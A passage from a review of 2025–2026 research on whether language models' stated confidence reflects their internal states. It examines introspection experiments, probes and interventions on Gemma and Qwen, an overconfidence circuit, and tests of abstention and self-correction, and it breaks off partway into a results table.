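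Song and colleagues repeated this with four GPT-4 and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, but they asked for a factual sentence in some prompts and a "crazy" one in others. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Other models given the same prompt and sentence predicted the temperature just as well, but neither their predictions nor the self-reports beat chance.

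This is a clear case of a report based on how the text looks. It is weaker evidence about confidence, because temperature acts on the model's scores after the network has computed them. The model could only infer the temperature afterwards, for example from words in the sentence to which it had assigned low probability. Whether the model recalled a fact, by contrast, depends on what happened inside the network.

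### Reports about internal activations

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel re-examined experiments that seemed to show models reporting their own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to the model's activations while it read them. The model then saw labelled examples and had to assign new sentences to the right group.

The model did well, but Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did at least as well using only the *input embeddings*, the fixed numbers that represent each word before the network processes it. The groups evidently reflected properties of the sentences, such as their subject. When the researchers instead defined the groups by an arbitrary direction in the activations, the model's accuracy fell to nearly what it would get by always guessing the larger group.

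They found the same weakness in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicts between what a model has learned and the claims in its prompt. The model had to predict which of three levels a measure of its internal "belief" fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for its learned belief. A classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and not the sentence that created the conflict, was right 50% of the time.

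The arbitrary direction is a demanding control, because a model could have useful access to whether it recalled a fact without having access to an arbitrary combination of its activations. So the result doesn't rule out self-knowledge. But labels computed from a model's activations aren't private to the model if the words alone predict them.

### Imitating tampering through the prompt

Another experiment does require access to the model's internal state. Researchers add a pattern representing a concept to the model's activations, then ask the model whether anyone has tampered with them. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that Claude models could sometimes detect the change, with few false alarms.

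Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This may make the activations unusual, but nobody has altered them directly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real tampering at rates well above their false alarm rates, but they also reported tampering in many of the gaslight trials. When the researchers offered "textual manipulation" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose tampering, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three.

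These models seem to detect that something is unusual without identifying the cause. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to have privileged access and also to represent something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity exceeds a threshold would have privileged access without any such representation.

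Grounded confidence doesn't need to meet that standard. A crude signal that something is unusual could make a model less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, and its confidence would then depend on its state in a useful way. But the gaslight result points to a possible error. If odd wording in the prompt triggers the same signal as a failure to recall a fact, the model may become less confident in an answer it can recall reliably.

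### Explaining and predicting its own behaviour

The best evidence for privileged access in this group of studies concerns explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and explained it. Other models then predicted what it would answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

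gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.30.

As a control, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped predictors more in all five families, by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and 4.3 for GPT-5. Some models may have benefited from seeing their own reasoning, but the Gemma models don't reason before answering and still had an advantage. But the other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain that the models' own did, and 5% to 15% of self-explanations misled every predictor. In a preliminary check, explanations also helped more when the model had stated higher confidence. This hints that stated confidence carries some information about the model's decisions, but the clearest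 cases could be easier both to explain and to be sure about.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage when the outsider could study the target's behaviour. They collected cases in which a model had done something unexpected and tested which edits to the prompt changed that behaviour. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after an edit renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of such edits on themselves and on each other, with 23,944 examples for each combination of predictor and target. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

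The two findings are compatible because the outside predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study saw one case and one answer, whereas those in Karvonen and colleagues' study had learned from thousands of examples of the target's behaviour. A model may start with an advantage because the same general tendencies shape its decisions and its explanations, but an outsider may be able to learn those tendencies from enough examples. However, Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier work by Belinda Li and colleagues did find a self-advantage for the same pair of models on a narrower task, predicting whether removing a hint would change an answer. They suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that their more varied task may require more training data to produce it.

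### Recovering confidence from written reasoning

An outsider can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, studied a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 270 questions. When the model answered without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.56. Making it reason for about 3,400 tokens raised the AUROC to 0.85. On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy barely changed, so better answers don't explain all of the improvement.

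They then gave the reasoning to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini. This reader listed the candidate answers in the text and estimated the probability p that DeepSeek would settle on each one. Podolak and Verma measured the reader's uncertainty by the entropy of those probabilities:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and rises as it spreads over more answers. If the reader puts 90% on Cambridge as Charles Babbage's birthplace and 10% on London, its entropy is 0.47 bits. With the longest reasoning, the reader's score predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.84, almost the same as DeepSeek's own 0.85.

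The experiment doesn't establish Podolak and Verma's conclusions that almost all the information behind the stated confidence was in the text and that the model has no uncertainty it can report directly. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often ordered the answers differently despite their similar AUROCs. The prompt also told DeepSeek to reason about its confidence, so the reader may have picked up remarks such as "I'm pretty confident". The probe results suggest that a model that states its confidence poorly without reasoning could still have a signal that it fails to report.

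A reader's success doesn't prove that the model derived its figure from the reasoning, either. The doubts in the text and the low figure could both come from the same internal state, or the model could settle on a figure early and write reasoning to match. To test whether the model used the reasoning, an evaluator could edit the text, for example by deleting every mention of London, and have the model state its confidence from the edited version. If the figure doesn't change, the model didn't need that part of the reasoning. In Li and colleagues' coin-toss experiment, models followed even their own miscounts, which is some evidence that they derived their figures from the reasoning.

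Even if the stated confidence depends on the reasoning, the doubts in that reasoning may be imitated. Podolak and Verma lengthened the reasoning by adding "Wait," whenever the model was about to stop, and a model may follow that word with a second candidate answer simply because such text usually continues that way. The doubts were informative, since average confidence fell to about 80% for wrong answers and stayed near 95% for right ones. An evaluator could test how much of the doubt came from the added word by inserting "Wait," into the reasoning for questions the model always answers correctly and checking whether its confidence falls there too.

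## Reading and altering the model's internal state

When developers publish a model's weights, researchers can look inside the network for what produces its stated confidence. They can also alter what they find and see whether the stated confidence changes. Both kinds of experiment work on hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. *Attention* carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at a token can't depend on anything later in the text.

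### How a probe works

To train a linear probe for stated confidence, researchers run the model on a few thousand questions. Each time they save the hidden state h at one token and one layer, and note the confidence c that the model states. They then look for weights w and a constant b that make

predicted confidence = w · h + b

as close as possible to c. The usual method, ridge regression, minimises

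Σ_i (c_i − w · h_i − b)² + λ|w|²

where λ sets the penalty for large weights. For a yes/no property, such as whether the answer is right, logistic regression turns the same kind of weighted sum into a probability. The researchers then test the probe on questions they held back. For confidence they usually report R², the share of the variation in stated confidence that the probe predicts.

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training labels as well as detect information in the model's internal state. A *control task* measures how much it can memorise. Suppose a probe predicts whether a model's answers about countries are right, and succeeds on 90% of new questions about the same countries. Researchers then toss a coin for each country, label all its questions "heads" or "tails", and train a probe of the same kind on these labels. Since the labels are arbitrary, the new probe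 can only succeed by memorising each country's label. If it also scores close to 90%, the original result is weak evidence about anything the model computes. If it stays near 50%, memorising can't explain the original result.

A control task doesn't rule out that the probe is detecting the type of question. Ruling that out requires comparing the probe with a predictor that is given only the question, like the small text encoder in Seo and colleagues' study.

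### Why readable information may go unused

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains some information, but the model may never use it. The researchers supply the probe's weights, and later layers of the model may not do a similar calculation. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues could read both stated confidence and correctness from the hidden state at several tokens where changing that state had no effect on the confidence rating.

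A model's stated confidence can also fail to reflect the information in its token probabilities. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) showed photographs of food to Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that accepts images, and asked it to pick the dish from four options. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even when the pictures were so dark that accuracy fell from 99% to 22%. With strong glare, token probability had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence. Many of the other comparisons are weak because the model made so few mistakes, only one in 100 on the clean pictures. Token probability was also unreliable on the darkest pictures, with an AUROC of 0.62.

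A probe can also appear to hold more information than the model's stated confidence merely because researchers fitted it to the right answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on the forecasting model EF-8B had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. But their AUROCs were 0.756 and 0.758, so the probe separated outcomes no better than the model did. The probe's probabilities were better scaled, but relabelling the stated probabilities might also have fixed their scale, as it would for Model D.

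### Five ways to intervene

To find out whether a model uses a hidden state, researchers change it. Five methods recur in this work:

- *Steering*: average the hidden states for answers with high stated confidence, subtract the average for answers with low confidence, and add the difference to the state while the model rates a new answer.
- *Patching*: damage the input so that stated confidence changes, then restore the original state at a single token and layer. If confidence recovers, that state carries information that can drive it.
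- *Ablation*: replace the state at one token with an average over many questions. If the rating changes, the model was using something specific to this question.
- *Swapping*: copy the state from one question into another and see whether the rating moves towards the donor's.
- *Attention blocking*: prevent one token from reading another, over some range of layers, to find the route that the information takes.

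Patching results depend on choices such as how researchers damage the input and how they measure the change. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) therefore recommends treating a patching result as evidence that the patched part of the model contributes to its output in one set-up, not as a complete account of how the model works.

### Where Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues used all five methods, mostly on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Their prompt shows a trivia question and Gemma's earlier answer, followed by a new line. It then asks for one of ten confidence labels and ends with "Confidence:". Gemma has to write the label straight away, without reasoning.

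Gemma could compute its confidence at that final colon, from the question and the answer, or it could compute it as soon as it has processed the answer and retrieve the result at the colon. The experiments therefore focus on the newline token just after the answer, where the model's state can't reflect the request because the request comes later. The token immediately after the newline serves as a control.

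For steering, the researchers took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 were right, so the two groups didn't differ in accuracy. Adding the difference between the groups' internal states at the newline raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effects were largest at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the control token had no effect.

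Steering can mislead by pushing the network into states it would never reach on its own. The weaker of the two main settings kept the newline's state within its normal variation. The stronger one pushed it slightly outside on one of two measures, although Kumaran and colleagues describe all their interventions as within range. But the same push at the control token had no effect, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain the effect at the newline.

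For patching, they replaced the answer's input embeddings with averages taken from other answers. On answers that Gemma had rated highly, confidence collapsed to the lowest label. They then restored the newline's original state and measured

recovery = (patched − damaged) / (original − damaged)

Restoring it at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% at the control token. If confidence had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would raise it to about 0.24. Restoring the colon's state in late layers recovered almost all of the lost confidence, as expected, because that state directly produces the rating.

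Ablation tests whether Gemma needs the newline's internal state to produce its confidence ratings. Replacing that state with an average partly disrupted the ratings, while doing the same to the control token had no effect.

These results don't rule out that the newline merely stores the answer and Gemma evaluates it at the colon. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues swapped newline states between questions, in pairs matched for length. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. Swaps between answers with the same confidence caused some disruption but no such shift. The newline therefore carries some information about confidence that still affects the rating when the question and answer are different.

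The information behind the rating seems to pass from the answer to the newline and from there to the colon. With a short prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's attention to the newline changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking the control token did. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and did so at earlier layers.

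That is only one of several routes. With the full ten-label prompt, blocking the link from newline to colon had no effect, probably because the more than one hundred tokens between them can relay the information. Preventing all later tokens from reading the answer in that prompt changed 70% of ratings, compared with 40% when only the newline could still read it.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma evaluates its answers automatically, before anyone asks it to. The timing is well supported, but it is slightly less certain that the evaluation is automatic, because the prompt opens with a statement that it will show an answer Gemma gave before, which may suggest that a judgement is coming. Putting the same question and answer into an ordinary conversation would remove that hint.

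### What the newline contains

If stated confidence were only a readout of token probability, it would be a first-order signal. To test this, the researchers calculated the average, minimum, maximum and variance of the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, and recorded the values for the first and last tokens. Together these six measures explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. Adding the hidden state at the newline explained a further 38%.

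Steering, patching and ablating Gemma's internal state at the token just before the answer had no effect on its confidence rating, even though that state determines the probabilities for the answer's first word. This is further evidence that Gemma's stated confidence isn't a simple report of how probable its words were.

The 38% was measured at layer 40, but changing the newline had the most effect around layers 21 to 26, and information passes from the newline to the colon mainly at layers 30 to 36. Some of what the probe detects at layer 40 may therefore be information that the rating doesn't use. The 38% may also be too low, because a separate analysis in the same paper, with a different penalty on the probe's weights, gave an R² of about 0.75 for the newline. The qualitative result is more reliable than either number.

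Kumaran's later study of Gemma 4 31B gives some support to the suggestion that this extra signal measures how well the answer fits the question. A probe for correctness was close to chance at the end of the question (AUROC 0.53) and reached 0.66 at the token after the answer, so the later state contains some information about the answer itself. But 0.66 is modest, and the same state was a much better predictor of whether the model would stand by its answer.

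### How far the result generalises

The pattern held in Gemma with a scale from 0 to 100, on mathematical problems and on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, swaps worked mainly in one direction, perhaps because most ratings were already high. The pattern also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, but steering had a weaker effect there.

Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers, was a partial exception. Patching at the newline recovered its confidence, and swaps there shifted it, mostly upwards, but ablating the newline had no effect. Probes read Magistral's confidence more accurately as its written reasoning went on, and most accurately at the last token before the final answer. Ablating the newline may have had no effect because the same information was available at many other tokens.

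None of these experiments varied the wording of a request within a format or gave the model a persona. Both can change stated confidence, so it would help to know whether they affect the signal stored at the newline or only the final step, in which the model turns that signal into a label.

### A circuit for overconfidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that make wrong answers sound sure. They used two models of three billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one, left everything else in the prompt unchanged and measured

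S = average raw score of high ratings − average raw score of low ratings

where the high ratings are numbers such as 80 and 90, and the low ones numbers such as 10 and 20. If S is large, the model is about to write a high number.

A model that recognised the right answer should become more confident after the substitution. S did rise in some cases, but Zhao and colleagues searched for a circuit only in those where it fell sharply. To estimate how much each connection between two components of the network contributed to the fall, they multiplied the change in the signal it carried by how sensitive S was to that change.

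The circuit the researchers found is small. Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, out of 527,743 possible in Qwen and 693,267 in Llama, cut S by 74% to 79% on two sets of open questions. Within each model, most of the top ten components were the same on all three datasets. Rewording the request for a rating changed more of them, leaving six to eight of Qwen's top ten in place.

The most informative experiment is a control on Qwen that replaced the right answer with other answers. For example, the model had said "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

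| Substituted answer | Example | Average change in S |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| The right answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated answer | Board game | −8.68 |

Replacing the model's answer with a plausible wrong one lowered the signal almost as much as replacing it with the correct one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to the answer the model gave, and hardly at all to whether an answer is true. Part of the drop comes from how the cases were selected, since a signal that starts unusually high tends to fall whatever replaces the original answer. Still, if the circuit tracked truth, its signal should have differed between "politician" and "priest".

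When the researchers repeated the search on the answers they had set aside, for which the truth *raised* confidence, none of the top ten components matched. Qwen may therefore have a separate mechanism that responds to truth in some cases, but this search alone can't show whether the mechanism would also respond to a plausible wrong answer.

### What the recalibrated scores amount to

Zhao and colleagues also weakened the circuit while the models rated all their answers, right and wrong. On the PopQA questions, Llama's expected calibration error fell from 0.570 to 0.018. Llama could have achieved this by learning to judge its answers or by giving every answer the same low confidence. A model that always states its own accuracy p, as Model A does, has a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of p(1 − p).

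The scores allow an estimate of the accuracy, p. At a high steering strength, Qwen's calibration error and Brier score on PopQA were both 0.170. A model gets these equal scores if it states 0 confidence for every answer and is right 17% of the time. The best constant confidence would then give a Brier score of 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141. Llama's scores before any intervention fit a nearly constant confidence of 79% and an accuracy of about 22%, so the best constant confidence would give a Brier score of about 0.17.

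| PopQA | Calibration error | Brier score | Best constant's Brier score (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unchanged | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.141 |
| Qwen, best steering | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| Llama, unchanged | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.17 |
| Llama, ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 | 0.17 |
| Llama, steering with the best Brier score | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.17 |

On these estimates, replacing the high figures with a suitable constant would give more than 90% of the best improvement in either model's Brier score. Llama's near-perfect calibration after ablation almost exactly matches what a model would get by writing about 20% every time. Moderate steering does slightly better than a constant, so some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones probably remains. On MMLU, Qwen's best Brier score was 0.263, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always writing 50%.

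The experiment is good evidence that the circuit raises ratings, but it only weakly supports the claim that ratings become informative once the circuit's effect is removed. Comparing AUROC before and after the intervention would settle whether they do. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern on PopQA, where its calibration error fell from 0.647 to 0.068, but the same doubt applies.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

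A model may have information about its accuracy but not use it when stating its confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that this is usually the case. They studied models of seven to eight billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and trained two probes on each. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. The other predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

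In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes predicted accuracy with an R² of up to 0.55 and stated confidence with an R² of up to 0.85. Miao and Ungar then compared the two probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when it states its confidence.

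Two probes can have perpendicular weights and still make predictions that rise and fall together. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and they are always equal. A probe that reads the first number and a probe that reads the second have perpendicular weights but always make the same prediction. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two arbitrary directions are also usually nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar compared sets of ten directions too, and found average angles of 76 to 80 degrees, against 79 for random sets. This rules out an unlucky choice of pair, but it doesn't show whether the predictions are related.

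The probes also came from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a rating. When Miao and Ungar instead subtracted average states, as in steering, the two directions were no longer perpendicular. Their similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its chances, and fell as low as −0.63 when it had to rate and solve in one reply. The negative value means that high-confidence states tended to differ from the rest in the opposite way to high-accuracy states.

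Miao and Ungar attribute the reversal to reasoning, which they think disturbs the confidence signal. But their combined prompt has the model give its rating before the solution, and they describe recording the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The reasoning therefore can't have caused the reversal, though the instruction to solve the problem may have.

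Recording so early also means that the accuracy probe predicts how well the model does on a question, not whether a particular answer is right. Much of its success could come from detecting how difficult the question is, which an outside predictor might estimate equally well.

Steering worked in all three families. On trivia questions, it lowered Llama's average stated confidence from 48% to 18% or raised it to 88%. Miao and Ungar derived the direction by comparing high and low ratings of the same question, using 11 versions of the prompt that asked for different levels of confidence. This removes the effect of question difficulty, but it also means the direction captures the difference between following an instruction to sound sure and following one to sound doubtful. Such an instruction affects stated confidence but has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

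They then connected the two signals artificially. For each mathematical problem, the probe estimated the model's accuracy, and steering pushed the stated confidence towards that estimate. Calibration error fell from 15–36% to 3–11%. The stated confidence now depended on the model's internal state, but only because the researchers had built a link that was missing or too weak.

### How much the rating depends on the answer

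Seo, Lim and Kim, who developed ADVICE, found that stated confidence barely changed when they swapped one answer for another. In Gemma 3 27B, however, damaging the answer made confidence fall sharply. These findings conflict less than they seem to.

These results come from different changes. Most of the ADVICE swaps were between plausible answers to the same question, while Kumaran and colleagues erased the answer. If a model only checks whether an answer is the right kind of thing, its confidence would change little when "Nevada" is swapped for "California" and a lot when the answer is erased. Kim and Kang's five models behaved much like this. They were about as confident in plausible wrong answers as in right ones, and had very little confidence in answers taken from other questions.

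The studies also used different measures. The ADVICE study compared the probabilities of confidence labels, whereas the circuit studies also tracked raw scores. Suppose a model chooses between "high" and "low", and a swap reduces the lead of "high" from 10 to 6 in raw score. The probability of "high" then falls only from 99.995% to 99.75%, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is below 0.001. A large change in an internal signal can therefore barely affect the label probabilities.

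Kumaran and colleagues also chose cases that make effects easy to see. They used only high-confidence answers in the patching experiment, and in the steering experiment they drew half the cases from the top three labels and half from the bottom three. They also told Gemma in the prompt that the answer was its own, which tends to raise confidence, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports.

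The results still conflict on whether stated confidence depends on the answer. When Seo, Lim and Kim replaced the answer with padding tokens, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stayed confident, but Gemma 3 27B dropped to the lowest confidence label when its answer was replaced with averaged embeddings. The larger model's confidence may depend more on its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It reports that stated confidence in image-reading models of four and eight billion parameters depended little on the image or the models' reasoning. But averaged embeddings are also a stranger input than padding, which may itself lower confidence. Testing both replacements on several sizes of the same model would separate the two explanations.

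In Zhao and colleagues' control, the signal fell by about eight points whichever answer they put in, so in those cases it depended heavily on whether the answer was the model's own, but not on whether it was true. This result conflicts with their claim that the circuit is further evidence that confidence does not depend on the answer. Together, the studies suggest that stated confidence in small models depends somewhat on whether an answer suits the question and whether the model would have given it, and only weakly on whether it is right.

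### An internal cause can still be imitation

A signal inside the network can cause a model's stated confidence without grounding it. Model C, for example, could recognise whether a question is about a capital or a battle, store the usual figure for that subject at the newline and read it out at the colon. Copying the newline's state from a capital question to a battle question would then raise the battle question's rating from 0.5 to 0.9. Kumaran and colleagues matched their swapped pairs for length but not for subject, so steering, patching and ablation could all give the results they found in Gemma even if the model worked this way. Such a circuit could also compute how sure people usually sound when they give that kind of answer, and the stated confidence would then be imitated even though it reflected more than token probability.

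To tell the two apart, researchers would have to combine these methods with a change in the evidence. They could use the bridge reports from the section on evidence, where swapping the sensor's two percentages in the short note lowered Model H's confidence from 75% to 45%. If copying the newline's state between the two versions of the note reproduces most of that 30-point gap, the stored signal contains the effect of the evidence. Copying the state between a note and an official report with the same percentages would measure how much of the letterhead's influence also passes through that state. For trivia, researchers would have to pair questions of the same narrow type, one about a fact that the model reliably knows and one about a fact that it doesn't.

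It is also unclear how much of this applies to the most capable systems. These experiments used open models of between two and 31 billion parameters, many of them released in 2024 or 2025. Current frontier systems usually reason at length before they answer, and outsiders can't run these interventions on them because the developers keep the weights private. Magistral is the closest comparison, and it depended less on the newline than Gemma did. If a system writes pages of reasoning before it states a figure, much of the relevant information may lie in that text, and researchers would have to examine thousands of tokens instead of one.

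## Testing whether the model acts on its stated confidence

An animal can't state a percentage, so researchers infer its confidence from its choices. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes the classic opt-out task, in which a monkey can attempt a problem for a large reward or decline it for a small but certain one. Over many hundreds of trials, monkeys learn to decline the hard problems. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes an early experiment in which rhesus macaques did better on memory tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. This suggests that the macaques had some information about how well they remembered.

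The same reasoning applies to language models. If a stated 60% is more than a phrase, a model that writes it should be readier to abstain, check or change its answer than one that writes 95%. How ready depends on the stakes. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores 0. An answer with confidence c then has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) · λ

which is positive when c is above λ / (1 + λ). If a mistake costs 1 point, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a mistake costs 9 points, it should be more than 90% sure.

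A monkey may opt out of a trial because it has learned that a certain kind of picture seldom leads to a reward, without assessing its own memory. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, researchers checked for this by testing whether opting out carried over to new tasks, and by withholding feedback until the end of a block of trials. They now broadly agree that simple learned associations can't fully explain the results. A language model could similarly decline a question because people tend to decline such questions in its training text, without assessing whether it knows the answer.

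### From confidence to abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* adapts the opt-out task in four phases. In Phase 1, GPT-4o answered 1,000 four-option factual questions and got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the token probability of each chosen option and rescaled it to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. In a separate request, they asked the model to state its confidence. In Phase 2, they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They also warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

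GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered the rest with 69.1% accuracy. When its token probability in Phase 1 was ten points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain in Phase 2. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was 77%. Token probability had about ten times as large an effect on whether it abstained as the question's difficulty, its wording or how closely retrieved documents matched it.

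Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models in the main analysis, even after the researchers accounted for token probability and difficulty. But it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it must have carried some information about what the models would do that wasn't about whether they were right.

Phase 3 tested causation by steering Gemma 3 27B. The researchers took 25 answers with a large margin and 25 with a small one, where

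margin = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining

and used the difference between their average internal states as the steering direction. Abstention was 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, compared with 28.2% without steering. This is weaker evidence about confidence than it looks. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, so the direction partly encodes abstention itself, and pushing along it could change abstention even if confidence played no part. The same problem affects the paper's estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence, because that shift includes the change in the probability of abstaining. The experiment also used token probabilities, so it doesn't directly test stated confidence.

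In Phase 4, the researchers told the models to rate their confidence privately and answer only if it exceeded a threshold T. GPT-4o's decisions depended about equally on the threshold and on its token probability from Phase 1. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, that gives a threshold of only 46%, so GPT-4o was far more cautious than its instructions required. Gemma 3 27B had the opposite problem and abstained less than 5% of the time at most thresholds. The researchers then generated 20 rewordings of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention. With 13 of the 20, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at the highest threshold.

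### Models that don't act on their confidence

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, set the stakes as penalties instead of thresholds. They varied the cost of a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points and let the models abstain. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models went on answering almost everything however high the penalty. These are some of the results for penalties of 10 points or more, where only answers with at least 91% confidence are worth giving:

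| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score | Score if software applies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The scores are scaled to make different penalties comparable. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

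Wang and colleagues take the better scores in the last column as a sign that the stated confidence was useful and the models failed to use it. But those scores are still negative, and a model that always abstained would score 0. The rule may have helped mainly by making the models abstain more often. If so, the better scores are little evidence that the models abstained on the right questions.

These results don't show that the stated figures are imitated, either, since a person can estimate the odds of a bet correctly and still gamble recklessly. The models in this study also had to work out the threshold from the penalty, whereas *Causal Evidence* gave the threshold as a percentage. Much of the failure may lie in how models turn confidence into a decision, because Gemma 3 27B began to abstain properly only after a change of wording.

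### Detecting and correcting errors

A model can act on doubt by changing its answer as well as by abstaining. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence predicts when it will reject and change an answer. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and stated its confidence. In a later request, the model saw each answer again, judged whether the answer was right and gave a second one.

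Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it accepted. Overall accuracy rose to 79.2%.

Token probability predicted Gemma's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.832. The results for wrong answers alone are more informative, because stated confidence can't predict those verdicts by separating right answers from wrong ones. For wrong answers, token probability was no better than chance (0.481), but stated confidence still predicted which ones Gemma would reject (0.737).

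Stated confidence didn't predict whether a correction would succeed. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.524 for identifying the correct new answers, which is close to chance. A probe on the newline after the answer reached 0.614. This modest improvement suggests that Gemma's internal state contains some information, missing from its stated confidence, about whether it can find the right answer.

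The researchers used patching, as in the study of Gemma's confidence ratings, to test whether that newline affects the verdicts. Damaging the answer left Gemma almost unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and restoring the newline's original state recovered about 74% of the lost ability. Erasing only that state had no effect, probably because the answer's last token carries much of the same information.

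A model relying only on token probability could reject its own answer, contrary to what Kumaran and colleagues argue. They reason that the answer it chose is always the one with the highest probability, but the best of four options may have a probability of only 30%, and a model could reject anything below 50%. The results for wrong answers are better evidence that the verdicts depend on something besides token probability.

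### The decision–truth gap

If stated confidence predicts a model's choices even among answers that are all wrong, it may be a better guide to what the model will do than to what is true. Kumaran measured this difference in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model first answers a question. A separate request, which doesn't mention abstaining, asks for its confidence. A third request shows the model its answer and asks whether to give it to a user or abstain. The *decision–truth gap* is then

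gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

AUROC for abstention is the probability that a randomly picked answer the model stood by had higher confidence than a randomly picked one it withheld. These are the results on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, for models answering without a reasoning step:

| Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: abstention | Gap | Token probability: gap |
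|---|---|---|---|---|
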